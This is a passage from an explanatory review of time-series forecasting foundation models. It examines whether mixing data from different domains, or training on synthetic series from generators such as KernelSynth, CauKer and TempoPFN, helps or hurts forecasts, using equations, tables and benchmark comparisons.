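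The bound assumes an ideal mixture. According to Genewein and colleagues, a network can come close to one only if some setting of its parameters can represent the mixture and training finds that setting. A network that is too small for ten domains, or whose training stops too early, can lose far more than 2.30 nats. *Delphyne* (Ding, Mittal and Gopal, 2025), for example, describes pretraining as learning a prior, but also reports measured harm from mixing financial data with other series.

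The inequality also holds for a series from an eleventh domain, but it guarantees only that the mixture does nearly as well as the best of ten unsuitable models. Ryabko (2020) proves in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* that even this kind of guarantee can fail if the set of candidate models is infinite. He concludes that it is better to make the set large enough to include the process that generates the data, even if this makes predictions somewhat less accurate. This supports breadth when developers don't know what kinds of series users will bring.

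If every domain had an ideal model, mixing domains could only increase the expected loss. Mixing can help only because real models learn from limited data. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020) explain one such benefit in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* by comparing fitting a separate function to each series with fitting one function to all of them. The single function can reproduce any set of separate forecasts because it can give a different output for each history. It may need to look further back, since two series can have the same recent values and differ only in earlier ones.

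The single function is also less prone to overfitting. If the number of functions that a method can choose from is |*H*|, and the data contain *N* independent observations, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*

$$E_{\text{new}}<E_{\text{training}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where the errors lie between 0 and 1. Suppose there are 1,000 series and a method chooses one of 100 functions for each. That makes 100¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations. A single shared function could come from a set of that size and have the same guarantee, so it can be far more complex than any of the separate ones.

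This argument does not require the series to be similar, although a shared function will probably fit similar series better. Observations in a time series are not independent, so the formula is only a rough guide, but the experimental results are consistent with it. Montero-Manso and Hyndman fitted a single linear model to each benchmark collection. These models were competitive with standard methods that fit every series separately, and used roughly a thousandth as many parameters. They did not show that such a model can forecast series outside the collection.

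### No free lunch, and which series people collect

Ross compares the objection of Dai and colleagues to the no-free-lunch theorem from machine learning. The theorem, which David Wolpert proved in 1996, is that all learning methods have the same average accuracy on unseen examples if every possible problem counts equally. For example, a series that goes up or down each day might have gone up ten days in a row. Only two 11-day sequences start this way, one ending with a rise and the other with a fall. If every sequence is equally likely, the history contains no information about the next day, and no method can predict it better than a coin toss.

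Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems are a small and highly structured subset of all possible ones. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. A one-line program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but a million coin tosses almost never have a program much shorter than the list of results. At most one in 512 random bit strings has a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string. Real datasets often compress well, so the theorem averages mostly over cases that hardly ever occur in practice.

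Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether one type of network can suit very different data. They took tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, arranged the columns as if they were pixels, and trained networks designed for photographs on them. The networks learned enough structure to guarantee better-than-chance predictions on new rows, even though the "images" had no spatial structure. This suggests that a network design doesn't need to be specific to a domain. However, each network was trained on the table it was predicting, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether training on flight delays would help a model predict clicks.

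shako's objection that people mostly collect and publish well-behaved series also applies to this reply, and developers then select further. Ross notes that the real data used to train Chronos-2 come mostly from climate, transport and energy, without large amounts of financial or health data.

shako suspects that part of these models' gain over older methods comes simply from having learned to avoid absurd forecasts. A badly specified ARIMA model can predict that a series will grow by 10,000%, and shako's production systems needed elaborate checks so that nobody would order too many shoes or build an extra data centre because of such a forecast. A model pretrained on well-behaved series has a prior against explosive growth. This would be a useful thing for domains to have in common, but a modest one. shako has no experiment that separates this benefit from others.

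The bound on mixtures implies that this selection matters most for series that are both unusual and short, like many of those shako had to forecast. If series like the user's have a weight of only one in 10,000, the penalty can be as high as ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. That is 0.38 nats per step over 24 monthly observations, but only 0.02 over 500.

### What the models do with a history

In *Dynamical Parameters*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) looked for general patterns inside nine forecasting models, including TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2. They generated artificial series with known properties, such as the slope of a trend or the frequency of a wave, and fitted linear formulas to estimate each property from the numbers inside each model. In 42 of 63 combinations of model and property, the estimates were nearly as good as those of a reference method that knew the type of series in advance.

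They then changed one property, for example by making the trend steeper, while keeping the random noise the same. The models' forecasts typically changed only 46% as much as the reference method's, and three models responded to a steeper slope in the wrong direction. The models thus represent general properties of series but don't use them fully. A weak response can be reasonable, and is easier to justify than one in the wrong direction, because the reference method used the fact that the trend would continue, while many real trends flatten out.

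Butera and colleagues tested how two other models, Moirai 2 and Timer-XL, use a long history. They gave each model the latest 24 values plus an older segment of the same series that ended two weeks earlier. On most of the four datasets, lengthening the older segment reduced the error much as lengthening an unbroken history did. They conclude that the models use the old values to identify the process that generates the series. But a two-week gap keeps the hours and weekdays aligned, so a model that copied the earlier weekly pattern would benefit too.

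Copying earlier parts of a series can be an effective way to forecast it. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, noticed that the original Chronos model often forecast by finding an earlier passage similar to the latest one and repeating what came next. They turned this into a short algorithm. Suppose the history is 2, 5, 9, 4, 1, 3, 2, 5, 8 and the algorithm compares runs of three values. The last three are 2, 5, 8. The closest earlier run is 2, 5, 9, which was followed by 4, 1, 3, so the forecast begins 4, 1, 3.

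Zhang and Gilpin compared this copying algorithm with six foundation models on 135 simulated chaotic systems, in which small errors in the starting state grow exponentially. With 512 past values as input, copying had the lowest average error. On real heart traces, its mean absolute error was 0.62 and the best model's was 0.68, though two models had lower squared error. The models tested included TimesFM 2.0 and the first Chronos, and newer ones may do better.

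Copying requires a close match in the history, and close matches are rare in a complicated system. Zhang and Gilpin show that the error falls roughly in proportion to *L*^(−1/*d*), where *L* is the length of the history and *d* is the system's fractal dimension, a measure of its complexity. Halving the error takes four times as much history if *d* is 2, and 32 times as much if *d* is 5. Copying also cannot continue a trend into values that have never occurred. Chronos did better than the copying algorithm when histories were short, partly because it could extend local trends.

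Language models contain similar mechanisms, known as induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that came after it. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that this is why language models trained on text can forecast numbers. Copying works in any domain where past patterns recur, so it supports the idea of one model for a whole data type. But because the copying algorithm uses no training data, it is weak evidence that broad training data helps.

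### Dynamical systems as common ground

Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective is Needed to Advance Time Series Modeling* that nearly all series come from dynamical systems, whether the subject is the weather, the brain or the economy. A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to rules. The only exceptions they name are completely random systems and artificially constructed data. That makes the category almost as wide as "time series", so the claim on its own doesn't help a forecaster much.

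Their more useful claim is that systems with different equations show the same few kinds of behaviour. Some settle at a fixed point, some repeat a cycle and others are chaotic. A room returning to its thermostat setting and a price returning to its usual level after a shock both approach a fixed point. The equation Dai and colleagues used for their control system can describe both. Different systems can also have tipping points, where a small change moves them into another kind of behaviour. Durstewitz and colleagues say a model can learn such behaviour without knowledge of the domain.

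Durstewitz and colleagues offer as evidence DynaMix, a forecasting model trained on simulations of only 34 dynamical systems, with about 0.01% as many parameters as Chronos. In their tests, which included real data such as traffic and brain signals, DynaMix often made better short-term forecasts than much larger general models. It was also the only foundation model tested that reproduced the long-run behaviour of chaotic systems, while the others settled into a flat line or a repeating loop. But in Zhang and Gilpin's tests, simple copying beat DynaMix both on forecast error and on a measure of long-run behaviour, so learned dynamics may explain less of its performance than Durstewitz and colleagues suggest.

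Durstewitz and colleagues acknowledge that real series are often noisy, record only part of a system and depend on outside events, but they say their methods can handle noise and accept outside events as inputs. However, if a shop's sales jump when a competitor closes, someone still has to supply the closure as an input, because neither past sales nor the general behaviour of dynamical systems shows when it will happen.

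## Does adding data from other domains help or hurt?

Researchers train the same network with and without data from other domains to test whether the benefit of shared patterns outweighs the harm of mixing. The answer depends on what they hold constant. Suppose a developer's computing budget allows a sales-forecasting model to train on at most a million series. Half a million series of river levels would replace half a million sales series, and would improve the sales forecasts only if the network learned more about sales from them than from the series they replaced. Ross defines transfer between domains this way, with equal computing budgets. A developer who has only 200 sales series can add river levels without removing any sales data, so the addition is more likely to help. Researchers call it negative transfer when the added data makes the sales forecasts worse.

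### Waves and volatility

Ding and colleagues tested the effect of mixing different kinds of data while developing Delphyne, their forecasting model for finance and other fields. They generated noisy sine waves whose height changes steadily over time, and series from GARCH, a standard model of financial volatility in which a large move makes further large moves more likely but doesn't help predict their direction. They trained one transformer on the waves, one on the GARCH series, and one on an equal mix of the two, using training windows of 32 steps and then 128.

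The table shows each network's log loss in nats, where lower is better. The loss can be negative because it uses probability densities, which can exceed 1 for continuous values like the ones in these series.

| Test series | Training window | Trained on this kind only | Trained on both | Extra loss from mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waves | 32 | −0.1330 | −0.0732 | 0.060 |
| Waves | 128 | −0.1020 | −0.0733 | 0.029 |
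| GARCH | 32 | 0.0882 | 0.1176 | 0.029 |
| GARCH | 128 | 0.0865 | 0.1137 | 0.027 |

Mixing did harm in all four cases. By the bound on mixtures, an ideal model that gives each kind a weight of one half loses at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, over a whole series. To compare this with the table, one has to know whether the table's figures are totals or averages per step. Ding and colleagues do not specify this, but the noise in the waves settles it. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, so even a forecaster who knew the exact shape of every wave would have an expected loss per step of

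$$\tfrac12\ln\!\left(2\pi e\times 0.2^2\right)\approx-0.19$$

Ding and colleagues' wave networks reached almost exactly this value after fine-tuning on 1,000 more examples, so the figures must be averages per step. Over 32 steps, the extra loss from mixing therefore totals 0.9 nats on GARCH series and 1.9 on waves. Over 128 steps, it totals about 3.5 and 3.7 nats, five times the most an ideal mixture could lose.

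Most of that loss was avoidable. An equally weighted mixture of the two single-source networks would lose at most 0.69 nats more over a whole series than the better of them. The mixture needs twice as many parameters, but it shows that one system can forecast both waves and GARCH series. The wave-only networks were themselves 0.06 to 0.09 nats per step above the minimum loss, a gap roughly as large as the loss added by mixing the training data, or larger.

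*Bi-level Heterogeneous Learning for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) attributes one kind of training failure, "gradient conflicts", to the usual practice of pretraining on mixed data. Each training step adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its current errors. If a parameter should be higher for waves but lower for GARCH series, the two adjustments partly cancel and the network learns slowly from both. A network with more parameters can use different ones for each kind of series.

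Ding and colleagues' networks might have been badly trained, so they ran a second experiment without networks. They used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a statistical procedure that finds which parameter values are plausible given the data, and supplied the exact formulas behind both kinds of series. The test series were waves of 32 steps. One forecaster used only the wave formula. The other used both formulas and weighted each by how probable it made the series, which is the same kind of mixture as in the bound. The second forecaster's log loss was higher (0.2937 against 0.2692), and its mean squared error was 6.5% higher.

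This extra loss of about 0.025 nats per step is unavoidable, because a faint wave can look like random fluctuation in 32 noisy steps. It is also about as large as the theory allows, staying within the limit of 0.69 nats if the forecasts covered no more than 28 of the 32 steps. (The weights were also approximate, since Ding and colleagues estimated them from 10,000 random draws.) But the limit applies to the whole series, so over 128 steps the unavoidable loss is at most 0.005 nats per step, whereas the mixed networks lost almost 0.03. The simulation also tested only waves. On a GARCH series, a forecaster certain it was seeing a wave would probably do far worse than one that considered both possibilities.

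### Financial data in a real corpus

Ding and colleagues then tested mixing on real data. They trained one version of Delphyne on LOTSA, a public collection of 231 billion observations from fields such as energy, transport and climate. They trained another with 15% of its data drawn from finance, including share prices, exchange rates and trading volumes. Without fine-tuning, the version with financial data did worse on the Monash benchmark, a collection of datasets from many fields whose training portions both versions had seen. It also did worse on ETTh2, a dataset of hourly readings from an electricity transformer, when tested during pretraining. After fine-tuning, the two versions performed about equally well. Ding and colleagues conclude that financial data cause negative transfer and that fine-tuning is the only remedy.

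Their detailed results are more favourable to mixing. They tested both versions at four forecast lengths on six datasets that they class as outside the pretraining distribution. Without fine-tuning, the version with financial data had the lower mean absolute error in 21 of 24 comparisons, including all four on ETTh2. On quarter-hourly readings from another electricity transformer, its error was 12% to 18% lower. Ding and colleagues suggest that the transformer data and the trading volumes have similar seasonal patterns. Trading volume and electricity use do both follow daily cycles, though for different reasons. Fine-tuning removed most of this advantage too.

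Adding financial data made the model slightly worse on data similar to the rest of its corpus and mostly better on less similar data. This could be because spending 15% of training on finance left less for the rest of the corpus, which matters most for data that closely resembles the rest.

### Which datasets help each other

Comparing two versions of one model can't show which combinations of data do harm. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested many combinations in *Does Cross-Domain Pre-Training Truly Help Time-Series Foundation Models?*. As Ross describes it, they trained a 10-million-parameter network on each dataset alone, on every pair, and on all of them together. They then measured how much the test loss on each dataset changed compared with training on that dataset alone.

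Training on all the data helped on only about half the datasets. On the others it made no difference or did harm, and the harm was large for retail sales and cloud-computing data. One dataset could also make forecasts worse for another that improved its own. Zhang and colleagues found that relatedness was a poor guide to what would help, since unrelated domains sometimes improved forecasts considerably while related ones made them worse. This counts against Dai and colleagues' view that broad training makes sense within groups of related domains, at least if "related" means belonging to similar industries.

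Ross gives the example of two collections of energy data, ProEnFo and BBench. Each of the other datasets improved forecasts on ProEnFo, but none helped much on BBench. He notes that BBench has ten times as many data points, which could explain the difference.

The example of the shop's December sales shows why size matters. With ten Decembers on record and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the shop's estimate of its typical rise has a mean squared error of 10. Now suppose that a second domain has records of 100 equally variable Decembers, and that a simple model uses one average for both domains, whose typical rises differ by 2 points. The shop's error becomes

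$$\frac{10^2}{110}+\left(\frac{100}{110}\times 2\right)^2\approx 4.2$$

where the first term is the remaining random error and the second comes from the difference between the domains. The shop's error has fallen by 58%, but the larger domain's falls only from 1 to 0.94. If the typical rises differ by 5 points, the shop's error more than doubles, to 21.6, and the larger domain's rises only to 1.12. A small dataset therefore has much more to gain or lose from mixing than a large one.

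Dataset size can't explain all of Zhang and colleagues' results. In this calculation, mixing helps both domains if the squared difference between them is below 10² × (1/10 + 1/100) = 11, and otherwise hurts both, but in some of their pairs it helped one domain and hurt the other. They suspect differences in how the series evolve and in sampling frequency, which is how often values are recorded. A weekly cycle takes 7 steps in daily data and 168 in hourly data, and a network that receives only the values has to infer the sampling frequency from them.

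*Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports more consistent gains for forecasters built on language models. Training them on several datasets instead of one reduced the mean absolute error in 20 of 24 comparisons on three sets of electrical transformer readings. But two of those sets record the same transformer at different intervals, so some of the benefit may have come from closely related data.

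### Sampling frequency and short histories

Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unicorn*, tested transfer between very different domains. They pretrained their network, Unicorn, on 14,386 stocks from mainland China, Hong Kong and the United States, then trained it further on road traffic, electricity use and other data from outside finance. They compared it with the same network trained only on the target data. The table shows the mean squared errors, averaged over three runs.

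| Target data | Interval | Time steps | Without stocks | With stocks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Hourly | 26,304 | 0.120 | 0.121 | +0.8% |
| Traffic | Hourly | 17,545 | 0.343 | 0.341 | −0.6% |
| Electricity | Daily | 1,096 | 0.265 | 0.241 | −9.1% |
| Traffic | Daily | 729 | 0.513 | 0.497 | −3.1% |
| Web traffic | Daily | 550 | 2.107 | 2.001 | −5.0% |
| Crime in Chicago | Monthly | 260 | 0.925 | 0.919 | −0.6% |

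Yuan and colleagues emphasise that adding the stock data did no harm. The stock data were daily, and results improved most on the three daily datasets. The daily electricity and traffic figures are averages of the hourly ones, so they differ only in interval and length of record. Short records probably contributed to the gains, since additional data helps less when a network already has 26,304 hours of electricity data. The interval seems to matter as well, because the monthly crime data had the shortest record and results on it hardly improved. Six datasets are too few to separate the two causes.

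When Yuan and colleagues also added the target's own training data to the pretraining mix, the error fell to 0.335 on hourly traffic and 0.119 on hourly electricity. They take this as evidence that a corpus should cover the target domain. But the network in this test trained on the target data twice, in pretraining and again afterwards, so some of the gain may come from the additional training.

*A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models* (2025) studies mixed frequencies on a larger scale. The researchers pretrained models on synthetic series and 1.58 billion retail series, the latter at intervals from a day to a year. They tested them on more than 100,000 series from the M1, M3 and M4 forecasting competitions and a tourism competition, all excluded from training. They also tested published models, including TimesFM and a version of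 Chronos, which both had an unfair advantage because they had been trained on M4 data.

According to the study's abstract, statistical methods and combinations of them still beat existing foundation models by more than 8.2% on a scaled CRPS and by more than 20% on MASE. Most series in these competitions are monthly or less frequent, and therefore short, which suits simple methods. This raises doubts about how well these models transfer, but it does not prove that mixing frequencies was at fault, since a network trained on one frequency might also have lost. The researchers also found that pretraining on synthetic data made one of the foundation models 7% more accurate. Synthetic series belong to no domain, so this gain can't have come from matching the subject of the test data.

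### When an untrained network does as well

In *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?*, Major, Razmadze and Shavit (2026) tested whether pretraining on many domains helps once a user has data to train on. They pretrained a small transformer with seven methods on the Monash collection, about 680,000 samples from many fields. They froze the network, trained a final linear layer on each of seven forecasting datasets, and compared the result with an identical network whose frozen parameters were random. The pretrained network had the lower mean squared error in 9 of 49 comparisons. When they trained the whole network on the target data instead, pretraining beat a random start in 3 of 35 comparisons.

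A random network can forecast because its parameters scramble the history but probably preserve most of the information in it. The trained final layer can then fit something close to a linear regression on past values, and linear regression is hard to beat on several of these datasets.

The count includes methods that are poorly suited to forecasting. One of them, LeJEPA, never beat the random network on these datasets but was the best of the seven methods on five of nine classification datasets. Pretraining was more useful for classification, where it beat a random start in 42 of 63 comparisons after full training. *InstructTime++* (2026) also reports that cross-domain pretraining improved classification on every dataset tested. In Major and colleagues' experiments, pretraining helped anomaly detection too. This conflicts with the flat-line argument that meaning should matter more for anomalies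 than for forecasts.

For forecasting, pretraining on data from the target's own domain worked best. It beat pretraining on the Monash collection in 34 of 49 comparisons and lost in 11. The Monash collection did barely better than the same number of synthetic series, with 25 wins and 23 losses, so real data from many fields helped little in this experiment. But some of the target datasets were long, such as the hourly electricity and traffic data, which left less for pretraining to add. Major and colleagues did not test zero-shot forecasting, where a randomly initialized network would be useless.

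In *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (2025), Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues tested TimesFM 2.0, TiRex and TimeGPT, and they argue that a model's zero-shot accuracy depends on how closely the new data resemble its pretraining data. On sums of sine waves with matching periods, TimesFM and TiRex had mean absolute errors of 0.13 and 0.11 over 128 steps. On sums of waves with unrelated periods, the errors were 1.13 and 1.1. But the second task is harder for almost any method. Waves with periods of 24 and 12 steps repeat every 24 steps, while waves with periods of 24 and 37 repeat only every 888. The models received 512 steps of history, so they never saw a full cycle of the longer pattern. Karaouli and colleagues didn't vary the pretraining data, so they can't tell whether the errors were larger because the series were unfamiliar or because they were harder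 to predict.

They also collected two years of daily electricity use data from a single home. SAMFormer, a network with 49,500 parameters trained only on this home, had a mean absolute error of 4.28, while TimesFM, with over 500 million parameters, had 4.49 even after fine-tuning. However, TiRex had an error of 3.78 without any fine-tuning, using the same history and forecast lengths. If the test periods were also the same, a general model with no training on the home's data was more accurate than the network trained only on that data. Either way, results from one household are weak evidence about the whole approach.

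### What small networks can show about large ones

Zhang and colleagues' network had 10 million parameters and Major and colleagues' had even fewer, while TimesFM-3 has about 330 million. Tests on small networks probably exaggerate the harm from mixing domains, because all the domains have to share the same few parameters. Some evidence for this comes from research on predicting fluid flows. *Cross-Domain Pretraining for Steady-State Neural CFD Surrogates* (2026) compared models trained on one dataset with models trained on two, four or six. The error on each dataset rose slightly as others were added, but larger models or longer training largely made up for it. However, the scaled-up models sometimes did worse on domains they hadn't been trained on.

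A larger model alone doesn't guarantee better forecasts. When Major and colleagues made their network deeper without giving it more data, its forecasts got worse. The 24-layer version beat the 8-layer version in only 3 of 21 comparisons. They acknowledge that a much larger corpus might change their results.

Some losses, such as the one from confusing faint waves with GARCH series in 32 noisy steps, will remain however large the network is, but those caused by conflicting adjustments or too few parameters can shrink as networks grow. Researchers could find out which kind dominates in real corpora by repeating the pairwise experiment with networks of 10 million, 100 million and a billion parameters, each given enough training. If adding the other datasets still hurt results on cloud-computing data and retail sales at a billion parameters, that would be much stronger evidence against mixing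 them than the same result from a 10-million-parameter network.

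## Can a model forecast a domain from which it saw no data?

A model that never trained on river levels or shop sales can forecast them only from what it learned from other series and the history it is given. Some developers train only on artificial series, using programs called generators to produce millions of series that don't measure anything real. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, added real data from only one field, its own servers. If such models forecast rivers and sales well, patterns common to time series across domains may be most of what a forecaster needs. But the developers may also have built their own knowledge of rivers and sales into the generators.

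### How a generator makes a series

Many generators start from Gaussian processes, the random curves on which Müller and colleagues tested their network. A function called a kernel determines what the curves look like, by giving the covariance between the values at any two times *t* and *t*′. Two simple kernels, with time in days, are

$$k_{\text{week}}=\exp\!\left(-2\sin^2\frac{\pi(t-t')}{7}\right),\qquad k_{\text{slow}}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(t-t')^2}{2\times 30^2}\right)$$

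Under the weekly kernel, values seven days apart have a correlation of 1, so every week is the same. Under the slow kernel, the correlation is 0.97 after one week and 0.07 after ten, so the series drifts smoothly.

KernelSynth, a generator built for Chronos, picks kernels at random and combines them by adding and multiplying. *Mix, Don't Pick* (Nagpal, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that draws one to five kernels from a bank of 41, and adds them 80% of the time and multiplies them otherwise. Adding the two kernels above produces a fixed weekly cycle on top of a slow drift. Multiplying them produces a weekly cycle that gradually changes shape, in which values one week apart have a correlation of 0.97 and values ten weeks apart have a correlation of 0.07.

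*CAUKER* (Xie, Feofanov and colleagues, 2025) adds causal links between series. Its generator, CauKer, draws several series from Gaussian processes and places them at the start of a random network. It then computes each later series as a weighted sum of its parent series, passed through a simple function such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Other generators add spikes and sudden changes of level.

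The table follows one invented series through these steps. The series has eight values and a cycle of four values, whereas real generators typically produce series of a thousand values or more.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 110 | 112 | 114 |
| Cycle (multiplied) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
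| Noise (added) | 2 | −0.4 | −2 | 1.2 | 0 | −4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Parent series | 102 | 122 | 102 | 86 | 108 | 128 | 114 | 92 |
| Child series | 6 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 19 | 12 | 1 |
| Child with spike and break | 6 | 16 | 46 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 22 | 11 |

The child series is half the parent minus 45, with negative values set to zero. The program then adds a spike of 40 at step 3 and raises the level by 10 from step 6 onwards. In training, a network might receive the first six values of the last row and have to forecast 22 and 11. The numbers are made up, but they could be the sales of a shop that had one exceptional day and later gained customers.

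Moroshan, Siems and colleagues (2025), in *TempoPFN*, also simulate values that random shocks push around while something pulls them back to a usual level:

$$y_{t+\Delta}=y_t+\theta(\mu-y_t)\Delta+\sigma\sqrt{\Delta}\,Z_t$$

Here *μ* is the usual level, *θ* the strength of the pull, *σ* the size of the shocks and *Z* a standard normal random number. Without the shocks, this is the equation Dai and colleagues used for their control system, with α = 1 − *θ*Δ. The generator switches at random between two sets of parameters, and the level can follow trends and seasons.

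### Forecasters trained on artificial series

Moroshan and colleagues trained TempoPFN, a network with 40 million parameters, on about 10 million artificial time series. They compared it with TabPFN-TS, which converts each series into a table and gives it to an earlier TabPFN model. That model was trained only on artificial tables, so it had seen no real data and no time series.

On GIFT-Eval, two models trained without real series, TempoPFN and TabPFN-TS, had relative CRPSs of 0.537 and 0.544 and relative MASEs of 0.797 and 0.771. TimesFM 2.0, which trained on real series, had a CRPS of 0.550 and a MASE of 0.758. So in 2025 a model trained without real data could match a well-known one trained on plenty of it. The current leaders are better. TimesFM-3's CRPS of 0.456 is 15% below TempoPFN's, but TimesFM-3 has about eight times as many parameters and also trained on artificial series, so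 real data can't account for the whole improvement.

Results on fev-bench count against Dai and colleagues' prediction that a model for every domain would only smooth the data. TempoPFN was trained without records from any particular domain, yet its point forecasts had 25.1% less error than seasonal naive. The reduction was 27.6% for TabPFN-TS, 11.2% for an automatic ARIMA and 2.3% for an automatic version of exponential smoothing, although the last two failed on some tasks.

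Chronos-2 did better still, with 35.5%. But unlike TempoPFN, it can use covariates, and *SynForecast* (2026) reports that Chronos-2 was trained for tasks with covariates or several series entirely on artificial data. Some of its lead may therefore come from better artificial data.

The newest of these models is Huawei's TAFSUT. Si Salem, Doroch and colleagues (*TAFSUT*, 2026) built a generator of artificial series with 24 components, including calendars with scheduled closures, bursts in which one event triggers others, and series that record only whole numbers. Before training on any real data, TAFSUT had the lowest error on both GIFT-Eval and fev-bench among the compared models that had trained only on artificial series. Its MASE was 2.65% lower on GIFT-Eval and 1.53% lower on fev-bench than that of a version of Chronos-2 trained only on artificial series.

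After the first stage of training, which used no real data, Si Salem and colleagues continued training the model on a mix of real and artificial series, leaving out data that overlapped with the GIFT-Eval benchmark. The resulting model had a relative MASE of 0.669 and a CRPS of 0.461 on that benchmark, almost level with TimesFM-3.

*Tiny-TSM* (Birkel, 2025) shows that such training can take little compute. Birkel trained a network with 23 million parameters on a single graphics processor in less than a week, using about 50 basic generators. On the non-financial part of GIFT-Eval, the network's mean squared error relative to seasonal naive was 0.541, against 0.542 for Chronos-2 and 0.655 for TabPFN-TS. Chronos-2 had the lower absolute error, 0.697 against 0.731 for Tiny-TSM.

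However, Tiny-TSM's results can't be attributed to synthetic data alone. Birkel describes the training data as "primarily" synthetic and does not give the share of real series. He also improved the forecasts with methods unrelated to training data, such as turning the history upside down, forecasting again and averaging the two results.

### Which artificial series help

Nagpal and colleagues tested how much the choice of generator matters. They trained two small networks, Moirai-Small and Chronos-T5-Mini, separately on a million series from each of 11 generators, an equal mixture of all 11, real series, and blends of real and artificial series. The table shows relative CRPS on GIFT-Eval. Each single-generator figure comes from one training run, and the others are averages over three.

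| Training data | Moirai-Small | Chronos-T5-Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Best single generator | 0.734 | 0.936 |
| Worst single generator | 1.194 | 1.976 |
| Equal mixture of 11 generators | 0.733 | 0.899 |
| Real series only | 0.830 | 0.779 |
| Best blend of real and artificial | 0.685 | 0.772 |

The worst generator led to 1.6 times the error of the best for Moirai-Small and 2.1 times for Chronos-T5-Mini. KernelSynth was the best for both models, but the rest of the ranking differed. A generator based on exponential smoothing came second for Moirai-Small and last for Chronos-T5-Mini. A developer who can't test every generator loses little accuracy by training on an equal mix of them all.

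Moirai-Small forecast better when trained on artificial data than on real data, but Chronos-T5-Mini forecast worse. The real series were a narrow sample. Hourly energy data made up 56% of them and five-minute transport data another 16%, because few other sources had long enough series. The artificial data may have helped by adding variety that the real series lacked. For Moirai-Small, a blend with 75% real series was clearly better than either kind alone. For Chronos-T5-Mini, the best blend was about as good as real data alone by CRPS and slightly better by MASE.

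Both networks were weak, so the comparison is limited evidence about larger models. With the best blend, Moirai-Small had a relative MASE of 0.984 and Chronos-T5-Mini had 1.019, so their point forecasts were about as accurate as seasonal naive. *Corpus Composition Matters* reports the same pattern, but it provides little independent confirmation because it describes the same two networks and apparently the same 11 generators.

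Moroshan and colleagues ran the opposite test by removing one generator at a time from TempoPFN's training data. Removing the generator that produces series that drift back to a usual level raised CRPS from 0.577 to 0.729, by far the largest increase. This fits the idea that persistence and return to a usual level are common to many domains. Removing any other generator raised CRPS by between 2% and 14%, and Moroshan and colleagues conclude that all the generators are useful.

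Their other results cast some doubt on that. A network trained on CauKer series alone had a CRPS of 0.600. Ten of the removal runs still included CauKer, and nine of those did worse than that. It would be odd if adding nine generators to CauKer made forecasts worse, but adding a tenth made them better than with CauKer alone. Chance differences between training runs are a more likely explanation, and they could also account for many of the smaller losses.

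### Classification

Xie and colleagues designed CauKer for classification, which means sorting whole series into categories, such as healthy and abnormal heartbeats. They tested two existing networks, Mantis and MOMENT, on 128 datasets. They froze each pretrained network, used it to turn every series into a list of features, and trained a simple classifier on labelled examples from the target dataset. The classifier had therefore seen data from the target domain, although the network had not.

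After training on 100,000 artificial series from CauKer, Mantis classified 78.55% of test series correctly. The original Mantis, trained on 1.89 million real series, reached 78.66%, but its training data included the training portions of the test datasets, which gave it an advantage. When trained on 100,000 real series from a different collection, Mantis reached only 76.73%. A random forest, a standard classifier, scored 73.25% on the raw values without any pretrained network. MOMENT, a larger model, needed 10 million artificial series to reach 77.49%, while the original MOMENT reached 78.85%.

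The networks learned little from artificial series that had cause and effect but no patterns over time. When Xie and colleagues kept the causal network but dropped the Gaussian processes, the series lost their typical trends and cycles. Mantis then fell to 73.49%, and MOMENT fell from 74.24% to 59.23% with the same number of series.

Accuracy also rose steadily as the number of artificial CauKer series grew, but went up and down as Xie and colleagues added real series from a standard collection. That collection has 12 million series from only 30 datasets, so much of the added data probably repeated what the networks had already seen.

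Xie and colleagues also trained small Chronos forecasting models on half a billion CauKer values. They found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between these and the original models, which had trained on 84 billion values. There may still be a consistent difference too small for their test to detect.

### Toto 2.0: one real field and artificial series

*Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) presents five forecasting models trained for Datadog, ranging from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters. The only real data in their training set, 42.5% of the total, were measurements from Datadog's own systems, such as processor use, memory use, response times and error rates. The rest were artificial series produced with TempoPFN's method. The models' design is close to that of TimesFM-3, so the most obvious difference is their training data.

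Khwaja and colleagues used a search program to try different data mixtures on a small network with 10 million parameters. The program could drop any source. The best mixtures had a large share of server data and no public time series, which the researchers had not set out to exclude.

On GIFT-Eval, the three largest models ranked above all other foundation models at release. Khwaja and colleagues compare models by their average CRPS rank across the 97 tasks, where lower is better. The 2.5-billion-parameter model averaged 20.3, the 1-billion model 21.1, the 313-million model 21.4 and the 22-million model 26.8. The best rival averaged 23.1 and Chronos-2 averaged 23.5.

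The three largest models also took the top three places on TIME, a benchmark of 98 tasks from 50 datasets chosen because other models are unlikely to have trained on them. This makes TIME a better test of forecasting on new data than GIFT-Eval. The largest model's average CRPS rank was 3.43, compared with 4.03 for Chronos-2.

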